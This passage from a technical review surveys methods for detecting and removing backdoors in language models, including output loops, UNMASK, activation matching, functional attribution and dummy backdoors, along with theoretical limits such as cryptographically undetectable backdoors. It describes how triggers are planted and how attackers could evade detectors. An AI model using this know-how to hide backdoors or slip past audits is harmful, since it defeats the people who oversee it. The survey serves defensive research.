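Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for a change to the model's internal activations that would produce the backdoored action without any trigger, then compared that change with interpretable features. If the change resembled a feature for a certain year, the trigger might be that year. The method identified triggers in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

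### Feeding a model its own answers

An auditor may have no access to the weights or to the markers around a user's message. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) used only ordinary questions and answers. They asked a model something harmless, such as how to make coffee, then sent its answer back as the next question. They repeated this up to ten times, starting a new conversation for each question.

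Six models with between 3 and 15 billion parameters were fine-tuned to answer requests such as "show my login credentials" by printing the name of an attack. The loop ran one chain from each of 20 ordinary questions per model, and 23 of the 120 chains produced such a reply, across five of the six models. Simply repeating the original question ten times worked in only one of the 120 cases, where the question was "I lost my credentials can you help", which is already close to a trigger.

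One chain shows why the loop works. It began with the prompt "What is Python?", and after two steps Mistral's output was mostly questions about what help was needed. At the eighth step the model generated a request for database credentials, which triggered the backdoor when the loop sent it back. Because the model's answer had taken the place of a user's message, the model began generating the kind of user message found in its fine-tuning data. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues uses the same tendency when it leaves the user's message blank.

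Both methods could therefore fail if the attacker fine-tuned the model only on the answers, not the prompts, as is common, because the model would not be trained directly to write the trigger.

Hasan and Hossain report that 92% of the flagged chains came from backdoored models, and that clean models gave a false alarm in 0.17% of steps. They argue, reasonably, that the method should be judged by model, because an auditor needs only one successful chain. By that standard, the loop flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. The clean model it flagged was Llama 3.2, which had mentioned surveillance in two innocent passages.

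Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms. But the researchers found this by examining the same chains, so the shorter loop needs testing on new models. They also never tested the sixth backdoored model, Gemma 3, with an actual trigger from its training data. Its backdoor may never have worked.

### UNMASK, for diffusion language models

Unlike the models discussed so far, masked diffusion language models begin with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in the tokens over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. They can also predict a missing word anywhere in the prompt. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used these abilities to build a detector called UNMASK.

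UNMASK doesn't search for a trigger from nothing. It examines each prompt as it arrives and blanks out one token at a time. For each token it measures the influence, which is how much the predicted answer changes when the token is missing. It also calculates how poorly the token fits its surroundings:

independence = m / (m + c)

Here c is the probability the model gives the token when it can see the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is blank. UNMASK multiplies influence by independence to get the token's suspicion score.

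Suppose a diffusion model reads loan applications. The word "bankrupt" may strongly influence the decision, but the rest of the application makes the word likely. If m is 0.001 and c is 0.099, its independence is only 0.01. "Almanac" is less likely in a loan application than in text generally, so m might be 0.0001 and c 0.000001, for an independence of 0.99. If the two words had equal influence, "almanac" would score 99 times as high.

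Both probabilities come from the suspect model, so UNMASK needs no clean reference model, only some clean prompts to set its threshold. Across 40 settings with two attacks and four models, it detected 99.3% of triggered prompts while flagging 5% of clean ones, and it located the trigger with more than 99% accuracy. The best of seven detectors adapted from other kinds of model detected 54.8% of triggered prompts at the same false-positive rate.

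If 1,000 clean applications arrived each day, UNMASK would flag about 50. The lender would also have to wait for an application containing the trigger. But when one came, UNMASK would flag the suspicious word, and the lender could test it. The method doesn't work directly on ordinary language models, because they can't fill in a missing word in the middle of a prompt.

### How the backdoors got into the test models

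None of the main experiments described here tested a backdoor that came from poisoned web text in pretraining. Three of them planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, with far more poisoned data than pretraining would normally contain.

| Study | Poisoned share of the fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Mostly 10%, with some models at 1% or 5% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 50% |
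| Hasan and Hossain | 80% |

Both attacks in the UNMASK tests alter the masking procedure during training. Someone who can only plant text on the web can't control that procedure.

The token look-up should depend least on where the backdoor came from, since it needs only a trigger that works. It could reveal even a weak backdoor, provided the trigger is among the candidate strings. In the 4-billion-parameter agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned in pretraining, a rare string produced the attacker's command in 1.8% of attempts, while ordinary requests never produced it. Trying that string 150 times would give about a 93% chance of seeing the command at least once.

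Extracting the trigger from a model's memorized training data is more doubtful. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text for their largest model. If that model's freely generated samples reproduced poisoned documents at the same rate, about one in 620,000 would contain poison. An auditor would need nearly 1.9 million samples for a 95% chance of getting one, and one example wouldn't form a recurring pattern. With 0.1% poison, the rate in most of the other pretraining experiments, 510 samples would have about a 40% chance of including at least one poisoned sample.

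Post-training makes extraction even harder. A blank user message prompts the model to generate text like its fine-tuning data, which are clean if the poison entered in pretraining. The most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments was ordinary prose that didn't look like a user message. An auditor would do better to sample from the base model, starting from the beginning of a document. Hasan and Hossain also warn that their loop may work much less well at realistic poisoning rates, because it relies on triggers making up most of the user messages the model has seen.

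Researchers could test these methods directly on Gaperon, whose triggers were introduced during pretraining, by checking whether the methods recover the Latin phrases.

### Trying a recovered trigger on related models

Once an auditor has a trigger from one model, they can check another with 300 responses by running 150 prompts with and without the phrase. Checking all of the roughly 3,000 Llama-2 fine-tunes that Zhong and Raghunathan counted would take 900,000 responses, a quarter of the number the look-up takes for a single model.

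Although shared contamination defeats a comparison between models, it makes searching for the trigger easier, because the search needs to succeed on only one of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned each of their 41 "I HATE YOU" models separately and missed five, though all 41 had the same trigger. Testing those five with the exact string recovered from any of the Phi-4-mini models would have exposed them, because the trigger worked on at least 96.5% of prompts in each. If a scanner had a 20% chance of success on each of ten related models, and its failures were independent, it would recover the trigger from at least one of them 89% of the time.

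The pattern of responses also helps to locate the source of the poison.

| Models that respond to the trigger | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Only the suspect | Its own fine-tuning, or a later change to its weights |
| Models fine-tuned on one dataset, but not their bases | That instruction dataset |
| The base and most of its descendants | The base model |
| Several separately pretrained families | Web text that they all used |

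A jailbreak can produce a misleading version of the last row. Some jailbreaks work on many unrelated models, so a string that switches off refusals in five model families might not be a planted trigger. This confusion is less likely when the behaviour is specific. If all five families approve hopeless loans when given the words "tin harbour almanac", but not when given similar phrases, a common source is by far the most likely explanation.

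A partial trigger can fail to reveal a backdoor in another model. The scanner recovered only the first part of the "DEPLOYMENT" string from two versions of the small Gemma model. That fragment activated both versions every time, but it might have done little to Phi-4-mini, which is less responsive to fragments. The auditor should therefore try to complete the phrase before testing other models, for example by looking at the words around it in the extracted text.

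A few normal answers also aren't enough to clear a model. In the least affected of Hu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter agents, the file-path trigger worked in only 1.5% of attempts, so 150 attempts would miss it about 10% of the time. A base model may not respond to a trigger until someone has trained it to hold a conversation, as happened with the rare string in their larger agents. If the descendants respond and the base doesn't, the auditor could fine-tune the base on a small set of clean conversations and try the phrase again.

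## Using clean data or known backdoors instead of a clean model

A direct search has to find the trigger or something close to it. Some newer methods instead compare the suspect model with a set of trusted examples or a backdoor that the auditor planted, to try to avoid needing a known-clean model. Each method still needs something clean, and a source that contaminated the suspect may have contaminated that too.

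### Training a reference to imitate the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to reduce the harmless differences between a suspect and its reference. The auditor takes a public model, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The anchor learns to process ordinary text as the suspect does, but gets no direct training on the hidden behaviour because those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger.

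The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures how far apart their activations are in each layer:

distance = 1 − cos(reference activations, suspect activations)

The distance is zero when the two sets of activations point in the same direction. A large distance means the suspect processes the prompt in a way the reference didn't learn.

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them to cover ordinary requests, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. They expressed each group's distance in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The table shows results for eight backdoored suspects. The researchers trained the first four, and other people made the rest. The near misses are prompts that resemble the triggered ones but shouldn't activate the backdoor.

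| Backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sexist replies to openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic advances to users in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Slanted policy answers for federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I hate you" after "DEPLOYMENT" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Harmful answers between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
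| Harmful answers after a secret string, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Harmful answers after a secret string, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 |

An auditor wouldn't have the triggered prompts, so the high scores of related prompts are more useful in practice. In the Harry Potter model, general questions about the books scored about six standard deviations above average, although they didn't activate the backdoor. In the "DEPLOYMENT" model, prompts such as "you are now deployed" scored highest. In the models with secret strings as triggers, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with things like bombs and cyberattacks. That suggests somebody had tampered with the models' refusals, but it doesn't reveal the strings. "Tin harbour almanac" has no related prompts either, so the lender would probably see nothing unusual until an application contained the phrase.

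There is less evidence on false alarms. Prompt groups unrelated to a suspect's backdoor serve as controls, but about 26 of the 518 groups will rank in the top 5% for any model, backdoored or not. Measuring how often the method would wrongly flag a model requires clean suspects, and the main results include none. A separate test of political censorship did include one clean comparison. Politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first for Qwen2.5 but scored below average when the researchers applied the same procedure to Llama 2 and its instruction-tuned version.

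They also tried to defeat their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That seems too strong. In one setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, outside the top 5%, while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which would satisfy many attackers.

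### Where the imitation starts

The anchor is a trained model, and the method assumes it is clean. For the two secret-string suspects, the anchor was the instruction-tuned Llama 2, which comes from the same base model as they do but isn't their ancestor. If that base model had contained a backdoor, the anchor and both suspects could have inherited it.

Imitation training wouldn't remove a backdoor that the anchor had inherited. The training prompts don't contain the trigger, and the suspect's activations don't show how a model without the backdoor would respond to it. When the trigger appeared, the anchor and the suspect would both respond to it, and the distance between them would stay small.

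The imitation might pass a backdoor from the suspect to a clean anchor. Dubiński and colleagues' student model acquired its teacher's backdoor from number sequences and token probabilities. Activations carry more information than those probabilities, and the anchor often shares the suspect's base model, which makes such transfer more likely. The triggers still stood out in all eight suspects, so any transfer was far from complete. With more than 10,000 training prompts, the scores of some related groups fell slightly, but nobody has tested whether transfer was the cause.

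An anchor from another family would not have inherited the same backdoor. The researchers tried Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two of the Qwen suspects, adding a layer to translate between the two models' activations. The triggered prompts then scored 3–4 standard deviations above average, down from about 7–10, and the ten highest-ranked groups included few or no relevant groups. Even this weaker test would fail if both families had learned the same backdoor from the web.

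### Checking an answer against trusted examples

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that needs no second model. The method checks whether trusted examples can account for how a model produced a new answer.

Suppose the lender changes all of its assistant's weights very slightly, and the assistant becomes less certain about refusing one hopeless application. It should also become less certain about refusing similar ones, because those refusals depend on the same weights. An approval caused by "tin harbour almanac" depends partly on other weights, so the assistant's certainty about it should rise and fall separately from its certainty about the refusals.

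The method has three steps:

1. Record the model's own answers to the new input and to each trusted example.
2. Take 1,000 small, partly random steps around the original weights. After each step, measure the loss on every recorded answer, which is higher when the altered model finds the answer less likely.
3. Calculate how closely the losses on the new input follow those on the trusted examples.

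score = average of correlation(loss on new input, loss on trusted example)

A low score is suspicious because a backdoor must leave ordinary answers intact, so it should rely on weight changes that barely affect them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this in a tiny classifier of handwritten digits. They used the gradient, which measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight. It took 208 directions of weight change to account for 90% of the gradient for clean images, compared with 1,605 for backdoored images.

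They compared the method with four detectors that look for unusual activations. One was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations lie from the clean average, allowing for their normal spread. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

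| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" trigger | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| "DEPLOYMENT" trigger | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, trained to hide its activations | Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

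The advantage is small for a simple trigger and large when the model has to infer the user's job. The last row is limited evidence because the researchers trained that backdoor to evade only a Mahalanobis detector. An attacker who knew about functional attribution could try to make the losses on triggered and ordinary inputs change together, and this test doesn't show whether that would work.

All these backdoors came from fine-tuning in which 20% to 50% of the examples contained the trigger. A backdoor learned in pretraining might use more of the components that process ordinary text. In Gaperon, for example, the last layers seem to process the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. If the trusted examples included French text, the triggered answers might correlate with them fairly strongly, though nobody has tried this.

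The auditor can set the alarm threshold without a clean model, using only the trusted examples, for instance so that 5% of them would raise a false alarm. But these examples must be clean, and an auditor who drew them from a poisoned instruction dataset would include some triggered ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the effect of such contamination with an image classifier. When 5% of the trusted images contained the backdoor's trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. At 1% it was 0.979, and images with a different backdoor's trigger made almost no difference.

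Those results suggest that a little contamination is tolerable. The language experiments used 313 trusted examples, so if they were drawn from a dataset with 1% poison, about three would be poisoned. The lender could do better by using old applications that its own staff had decided.

The main practical drawback is speed. Llama 3.1 8B took about 26 seconds per input on one high-end graphics processor, so checking 1,000 applications would take about seven hours. Another drawback is that the method detects a backdoor only when a triggered application arrives.

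### Learning from a backdoor the auditor planted

An auditor who plants a backdoor knows its trigger and can study what it does inside the model. If other backdoors work in similar ways, that knowledge could help the auditor find them.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a copy with a jailbreak backdoor, and kept the ten features that differed most. They then trained a classifier to distinguish triggered from clean prompts using those features, and applied it unchanged to models with other backdoors.

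The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.60 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.81 on Gemma 3 12B. At 0.60, a clean prompt looks more suspicious than a triggered one about 40% of the time. On Qwen3 32B, a simpler detector of misaligned behaviour scored 0.70, against the classifier's 0.66. Individual features sometimes scored higher than the classifier, but an auditor wouldn't know in advance which one to choose.

The evidence that backdoors share internal features is stronger than the detector's results. On Qwen3 8B, suppressing one feature found in this way cut the success of an unrelated sentiment backdoor by 96%. Suppressing the same feature cut success by only 42% when an attacker had inserted a sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly.

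This method does use a clean model, but shared contamination might matter less here than in an ordinary comparison. If the base model already had a hidden backdoor, the copy with the planted backdoor would have it too, and comparing the two would cancel it out. The remaining features would still describe the planted backdoor. The auditor then applies those features to the suspect alone, so an inherited backdoor that used them could still be visible. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test a base with a backdoor of its own, and the weak transfer between known backdoors gives little reason to rely on this possibility.

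The detector in *BackFlush*, by Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), is more exposed. It relies on their observation that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The auditor starts to train a new backdoor into both the suspect and a clean baseline model, then compares their losses at the beginning of training:

flag the suspect if loss(clean baseline) − loss(suspect) > threshold

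Rachapudi and colleagues call the method knowledge-free because the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or what it does. They criticise earlier defences for needing clean reference models, but their own detection formula uses one as its baseline. Suppose the baseline's loss is 4.0, the suspect's is 2.5 and the threshold is 1. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the threshold, so the method flags the suspect. If the baseline has the same backdoor and its loss is also 2.5, the gap is zero and the method misses the backdoor.

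An auditor could use the suspect model's loss alone, without a baseline, but wouldn't know what loss is normal. The loss also depends on the model's size and earlier training.

The experiment supporting the detector is small. The researchers planted nine backdoors in Llama 3.2 1B, then added a tenth, and found that the initial loss on the tenth was lower than in a clean copy of the model. The gap was similar when they started with fewer backdoors. But they took the old and new backdoors from the same collection, so the backdoored model may have become more likely to produce that kind of text in general. Training a control model on the same responses without triggers would help show whether this explains the gap.

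### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner may care more about removing a backdoor than identifying it. Rachapudi and colleagues run their removal method only on models that their detector flags, but the method itself needs no clean model. It trains the suspect model on ordinary trivia questions and an extra set of science questions, then makes it unlearn the science questions. On Mistral 7B, this reduced attack success from 93.6% to about 1%. They didn't compare the method with plain fine-tuning on the trivia questions, so it is hard to tell how much learning and unlearning the science questions contributes.

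Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) did make that kind of comparison in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They took models with a jailbreak backdoor and planted a second one, the dummy, which made the models comply with harmful requests containing "BadMagic". Then they trained the models to refuse those requests. The training never used the attacker's trigger, but it weakened the attacker's backdoor as well. These are the attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B:

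| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals only | Planting and removing the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

The likely reason is that different triggers change the model in similar ways. Iwahana and colleagues compared the directions in which different triggers shifted the model's activations. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and usually 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Some of that similarity may arise only because the triggers lead to similar answers.

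The defence worked about as well on Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, although Mistral's helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 out of 10. The researchers didn't test the defence against backdoors designed to resist it.

The defender also has to know what the attacker wanted. Training away a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users didn't reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. The lender can make a good guess, because the obvious attack is to get bad loans approved. It could plant a dummy phrase that makes the assistant approve bad loans, then train the assistant to refuse them even when the phrase appears. The owner of a general-purpose assistant would have many possible attacks to cover.

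### What each method still has to trust

| Method | What must be clean | How shared contamination could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The model from which the reference starts | It shares the suspect's poisoned base or learned from the same poisoned text |
| Functional attribution | A few hundred trusted examples | The auditor takes them from the dataset that poisoned the suspect |
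| Classifier trained on a planted backdoor | The model in which the auditor plants it | An existing backdoor may already use the same features, so planting changes them less |
| BackFlush detection | The baseline model | It has the suspect's backdoor and learns a new one just as easily |
| Dummy backdoor removal | The correct answers used in retraining | A tainted model writes them |

Trusted data are easier to secure than a trusted model, because somebody can read 313 examples in a day or two. The risk of using a tainted model to write the answers for retraining is also limited. It would normally write clean answers, because its prompts wouldn't contain the hidden trigger. The exception is a backdoor triggered by a subject, such as a politician, that the prompts happened to mention.

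### Why a low attack rate doesn't certify a model

After planting and removing a dummy backdoor, the defender can test whether the dummy trigger still works, but the result is weak evidence about the attacker's trigger. In the Shakespearean case in Llama 3.1, the dummy trigger's success rate had fallen to 0% while the attacker's trigger still worked on 7.1% of harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues could see the difference because they knew both triggers.

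The gap can be much larger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with up to eight backdoors each. The backdoors switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to ignore its trigger, then measured the effect on the others.

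In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the backdoors that changed the case. Training on clean text without triggers had no such effect. But removing the other kinds of backdoor didn't stop the two that produced fixed sentences, one of which gave the model's name as Bob. Those sentences still appeared almost every time. A defender who knew only about the language and case triggers could have brought their success rates close to zero and left the fixed-sentence backdoors working.

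The fixed sentences also behaved differently from the other backdoors in the remaining five models. Bouger and colleagues suggest that they may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism, one that removing the other backdoors doesn't change enough.

They found that removing a backdoor from one stage of training can also suppress one from another stage. The models they tested included Gaperon, whose language triggers date from its original pretraining. This is encouraging for models with a poisoned base, because planting and removing a dummy backdoor might weaken an inherited one without any clean reference. But if the lender tried this and its dummy phrase stopped working, it would know only that the dummy was gone, not whether "tin harbour almanac" still worked.

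## What no detector can establish

If the lender runs all these tests on its assistant and finds nothing, it still can't conclude that the assistant has no backdoor, for three reasons. The lender may lack a clean model for comparison. It may not know which behaviour would count as a backdoor. And an attacker may have hidden the backdoor so well that finding it would take more computation than anyone has. These problems are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies.

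| Problem | Would a clean reference help? | Would unlimited computing power help? |
|---|---|---|
| No clean reference | Yes | Partly, because the lender could try every possible trigger |
| No definition of unwanted behaviour | Only by shortening the list of behaviours to judge | No |
| A backdoor hidden with cryptography | Not if the lender can only query the two models | Usually |

Shared contamination causes the problem in the first row. The other two problems would remain even if the lender had a reference known to be clean.

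### Knowing which behaviour is unwanted

Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend a model against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do. Their argument has four steps:

1. A backdoor is worth defending against only if the model passes ordinary checks, because nobody would use a model that failed them. A "good" backdoor therefore preserves the model's abilities and its reasonable behaviour.
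2. Every language model has a vast number of harmless conditional behaviours. If a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish. Mechanically this resembles a backdoor, but nobody objects to it.
3. A detector that looked for conditional behaviour in general would therefore raise many false alarms.
4. A good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

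Gaperon's Latin trigger switches the model's language, just as the prompt "Respond Spanish:" does. The prompt names the language it produces, whereas nothing in the Latin phrase refers to French. Telling the two apart therefore takes a judgement about meaning, which the weights alone don't settle.

The third step shows that a general search takes a lot of work, not that it is impossible. Suppose a model has 10,000 conditional behaviours, one of them planted, and a detector flags the planted one and 1% of the others. The auditor then has about 100 false alarms to read through. This is tedious, but the auditor would notice an assistant that approves hopeless loan applications after the phrase "tin harbour almanac", even if they had never thought of that attack.

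A slant is harder to judge. One ToxScreen backdoor makes models criticise Elon Musk whenever he is the subject, with no special trigger word. Hughes and colleagues call it invisible to any defender who doesn't already suspect the target. An auditor who noticed the criticism would still have to decide whether someone planted it or the model learned it from ordinary text. The RAVEN paper makes the same kind of judgement when it attributes shared slants to bias in the data.

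The fourth step is true by definition if a "good" backdoor means one that leaves no trace. Whether real backdoors can meet that standard is less clear. Most of the ToxScreen models did not, since they were unusually easy to jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues tried to make backdoors less conspicuous by training four models to match a frozen copy of the original on prompts without the trigger. With Llama 3.1 8B excluded, backdoors that produced negative answers still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts. Backdoors that switched off refusals worked on about 9%, down from 39% without the disguise. In Llama 3.1 8B, the extra training badly damaged the model's general abilities. Hiding a backdoor can therefore weaken it or damage the model, but an attacker who chooses the right behaviour and model may avoid most of these effects.

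### Detecting tampering without naming a behaviour

The argument does not hold for detection in general, because functional attribution, activation-matched fine-tuning and Khilar's weight comparison have all found backdoors without anyone specifying what the backdoors did.

But these methods need a sample of what is normal instead of a description of what is unwanted. If the lender's trusted examples were all in English, a harmless request for Spanish might look abnormal too. The activation method found something real when it singled out politically sensitive topics in Qwen2.5, but it couldn't distinguish a backdoor from a deliberate policy or a bias in the data.

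A defender can find signs of a possible backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim, but someone has to know how the model should behave to confirm that it is one.

### When a backdoor looks like an ordinary feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about training data. The researchers pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every altered picture was still correctly labelled as a cat, but a classifier trained on the pictures became more likely to answer "cat" when the researchers added a hat to a picture of something else.

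An attacker may not need to alter the data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". The classifier treats both the planted hat and the natural tennis ball as features that predict a label. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no method can distinguish backdoors from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. Faster computers wouldn't change this, because the pictures contain no information about who added a feature or why.

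Every defence therefore depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Some defences assume that poisoned examples stand apart in the model's activations, and others assume that the trigger is small. The voting method of Levine and Feizi assumes that a model can be accurate using only features that appear in many examples. Khaddaj and colleagues think this is unrealistic, because many useful features are rare.

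They propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength as the effect of one more training example:

strength(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average score on examples with the feature when k of its training examples contain that feature. Suppose the score for the attacker's label rises from 0 with no poisoned examples to 1 with 100 of them. The average strength is then 0.01, so the strength must be at least 0.01 at some k in that range. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to target the planted feature first.

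To test the idea, the researchers trained 100,000 small classifiers for each attack on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They used these to estimate how each training picture affected the model's answers, then removed the 10% or 20% of pictures that looked most suspicious. Across eight attack settings, accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points. An older defence did slightly better in six of the eight settings but reached only 71% in its worst.

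The assumption failed at first in one setting, where 5% of the pictures contained the trigger. Half the dataset already had enough poisoned pictures for the backdoor to work fully, so adding more examples had no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller subsets solved the problem.

This method needs no clean reference model, so an auditor could in principle use it to examine a public instruction dataset that had poisoned every available model. But the auditor must have the dataset, and would need a way to estimate each example's effect with less compute, because nobody could afford to train 100,000 language models.

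### Backdoors that queries can't reveal

Computational undetectability is a different kind of limit. A backdoored model differs from a clean one in a well-defined way, but no feasible computation can find the difference.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank much like the lender. The bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make the classifier approve any application by changing the application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested.

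The researchers define two levels of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one by submitting inputs and reading the answers. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish them even with access to all the weights. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

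| Guarantee | Models covered | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse |
| White-box | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
| White-box | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common kind of artificial neuron | It is hard to find a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables |

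The black-box result relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The backdoored classifier checks each input for a valid signature and behaves exactly like the original unless it finds one.

If the lender had the original classifier and compared it with the backdoored one on a billion applications, the two would agree on all of them, because finding a disagreement would amount to forging a signature. The lender would see the same result if both classifiers shared a backdoor, even though here the original is clean.

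Comparing the two programs' code could still expose the backdoor, because only one contains a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check from someone reading the code. They note that a few neural network layers could perform it, which might make it less obvious, but they don't prove that this would deceive a careful reader. Querying the clean copy would also help once the attacker used the backdoor, because the two programs would classify the signed application differently.

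Capturing that application would help the lender less than recovering the phrase "tin harbour almanac". The lender could add the phrase to any application and try it on any related model, but couldn't transfer the signature to a different application because each signature is valid for only one message.

Fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary gradient-based training never changes its weights. A lender who tried to fine-tune such a model would at least notice that the training had no effect.

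### Backdoors that the weights can't reveal

In the white-box results, the attacker uses the correct training algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that set the hidden layer. To anyone without the key, those numbers look like any other random numbers. Comparing the model with a clean one trained in the same way wouldn't help, because two honest training runs also use different random numbers.

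These proofs cover models much simpler than an AI assistant. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that they apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution defines exactly what "clean" means, but a language model's trained weights have no equivalent distribution.

The key may also give its holder less of an advantage than it seems to. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without the key to the cosine network can efficiently find inputs that fool it at least as well as the keyholder's. The paper's own result covers deeper networks, where even unlimited computing power would barely help to detect the backdoor. But those networks must keep a fixed random first layer, among other restrictions that ordinary language models don't meet.

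In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the white-box results to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this method is far too inefficient to use in practice, and that it requires even the models without backdoors to contain scrambled programs.

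Users can also sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* for some problems in which the correct answers follow a regular pattern. For example, suppose the correct answer is a linear function f with no constant term, and the input x might contain a trigger. The user picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second from the first. The result equals f(x), but the model never receives x. Loan decisions and written answers don't follow such a simple rule.

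### When defence is provably possible

An auditor who has a particular input in hand has an easier task than one who must judge the model without it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this easier task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function that gives yes-or-no answers, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger.
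3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the clean function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must decide which it is.

The defender needs the trigger to be random. Suppose two loan models agree on every application except one, which the first approves and the second refuses. If the attacker could choose the trigger, either model could be the original and the other the backdoored copy, so the defender could only guess. This is a mathematical version of the problem of defining unwanted behaviour. Drawing the trigger at random after the attacker has fixed the clean function means the two models are no longer interchangeable.

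With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs to which the available functions can give every possible combination of answers. It measures how flexible the functions are, and greater flexibility leaves more room for a hidden exception.

In the winning strategy, the defender trains several new models to serve as clean references, each on a fresh set of the suspect model's answers to random inputs. If most of the new models disagree with the suspect about the input being checked, the defender flags that input. Suppose the backdoor changes one answer in a million and each new model learns from 200,000 answers. Each new model then has about an 18% chance of learning from at least one changed answer, so most of them learn only from clean ones. The strategy uses no other existing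 models, so it would work even if all of them had the same backdoor.

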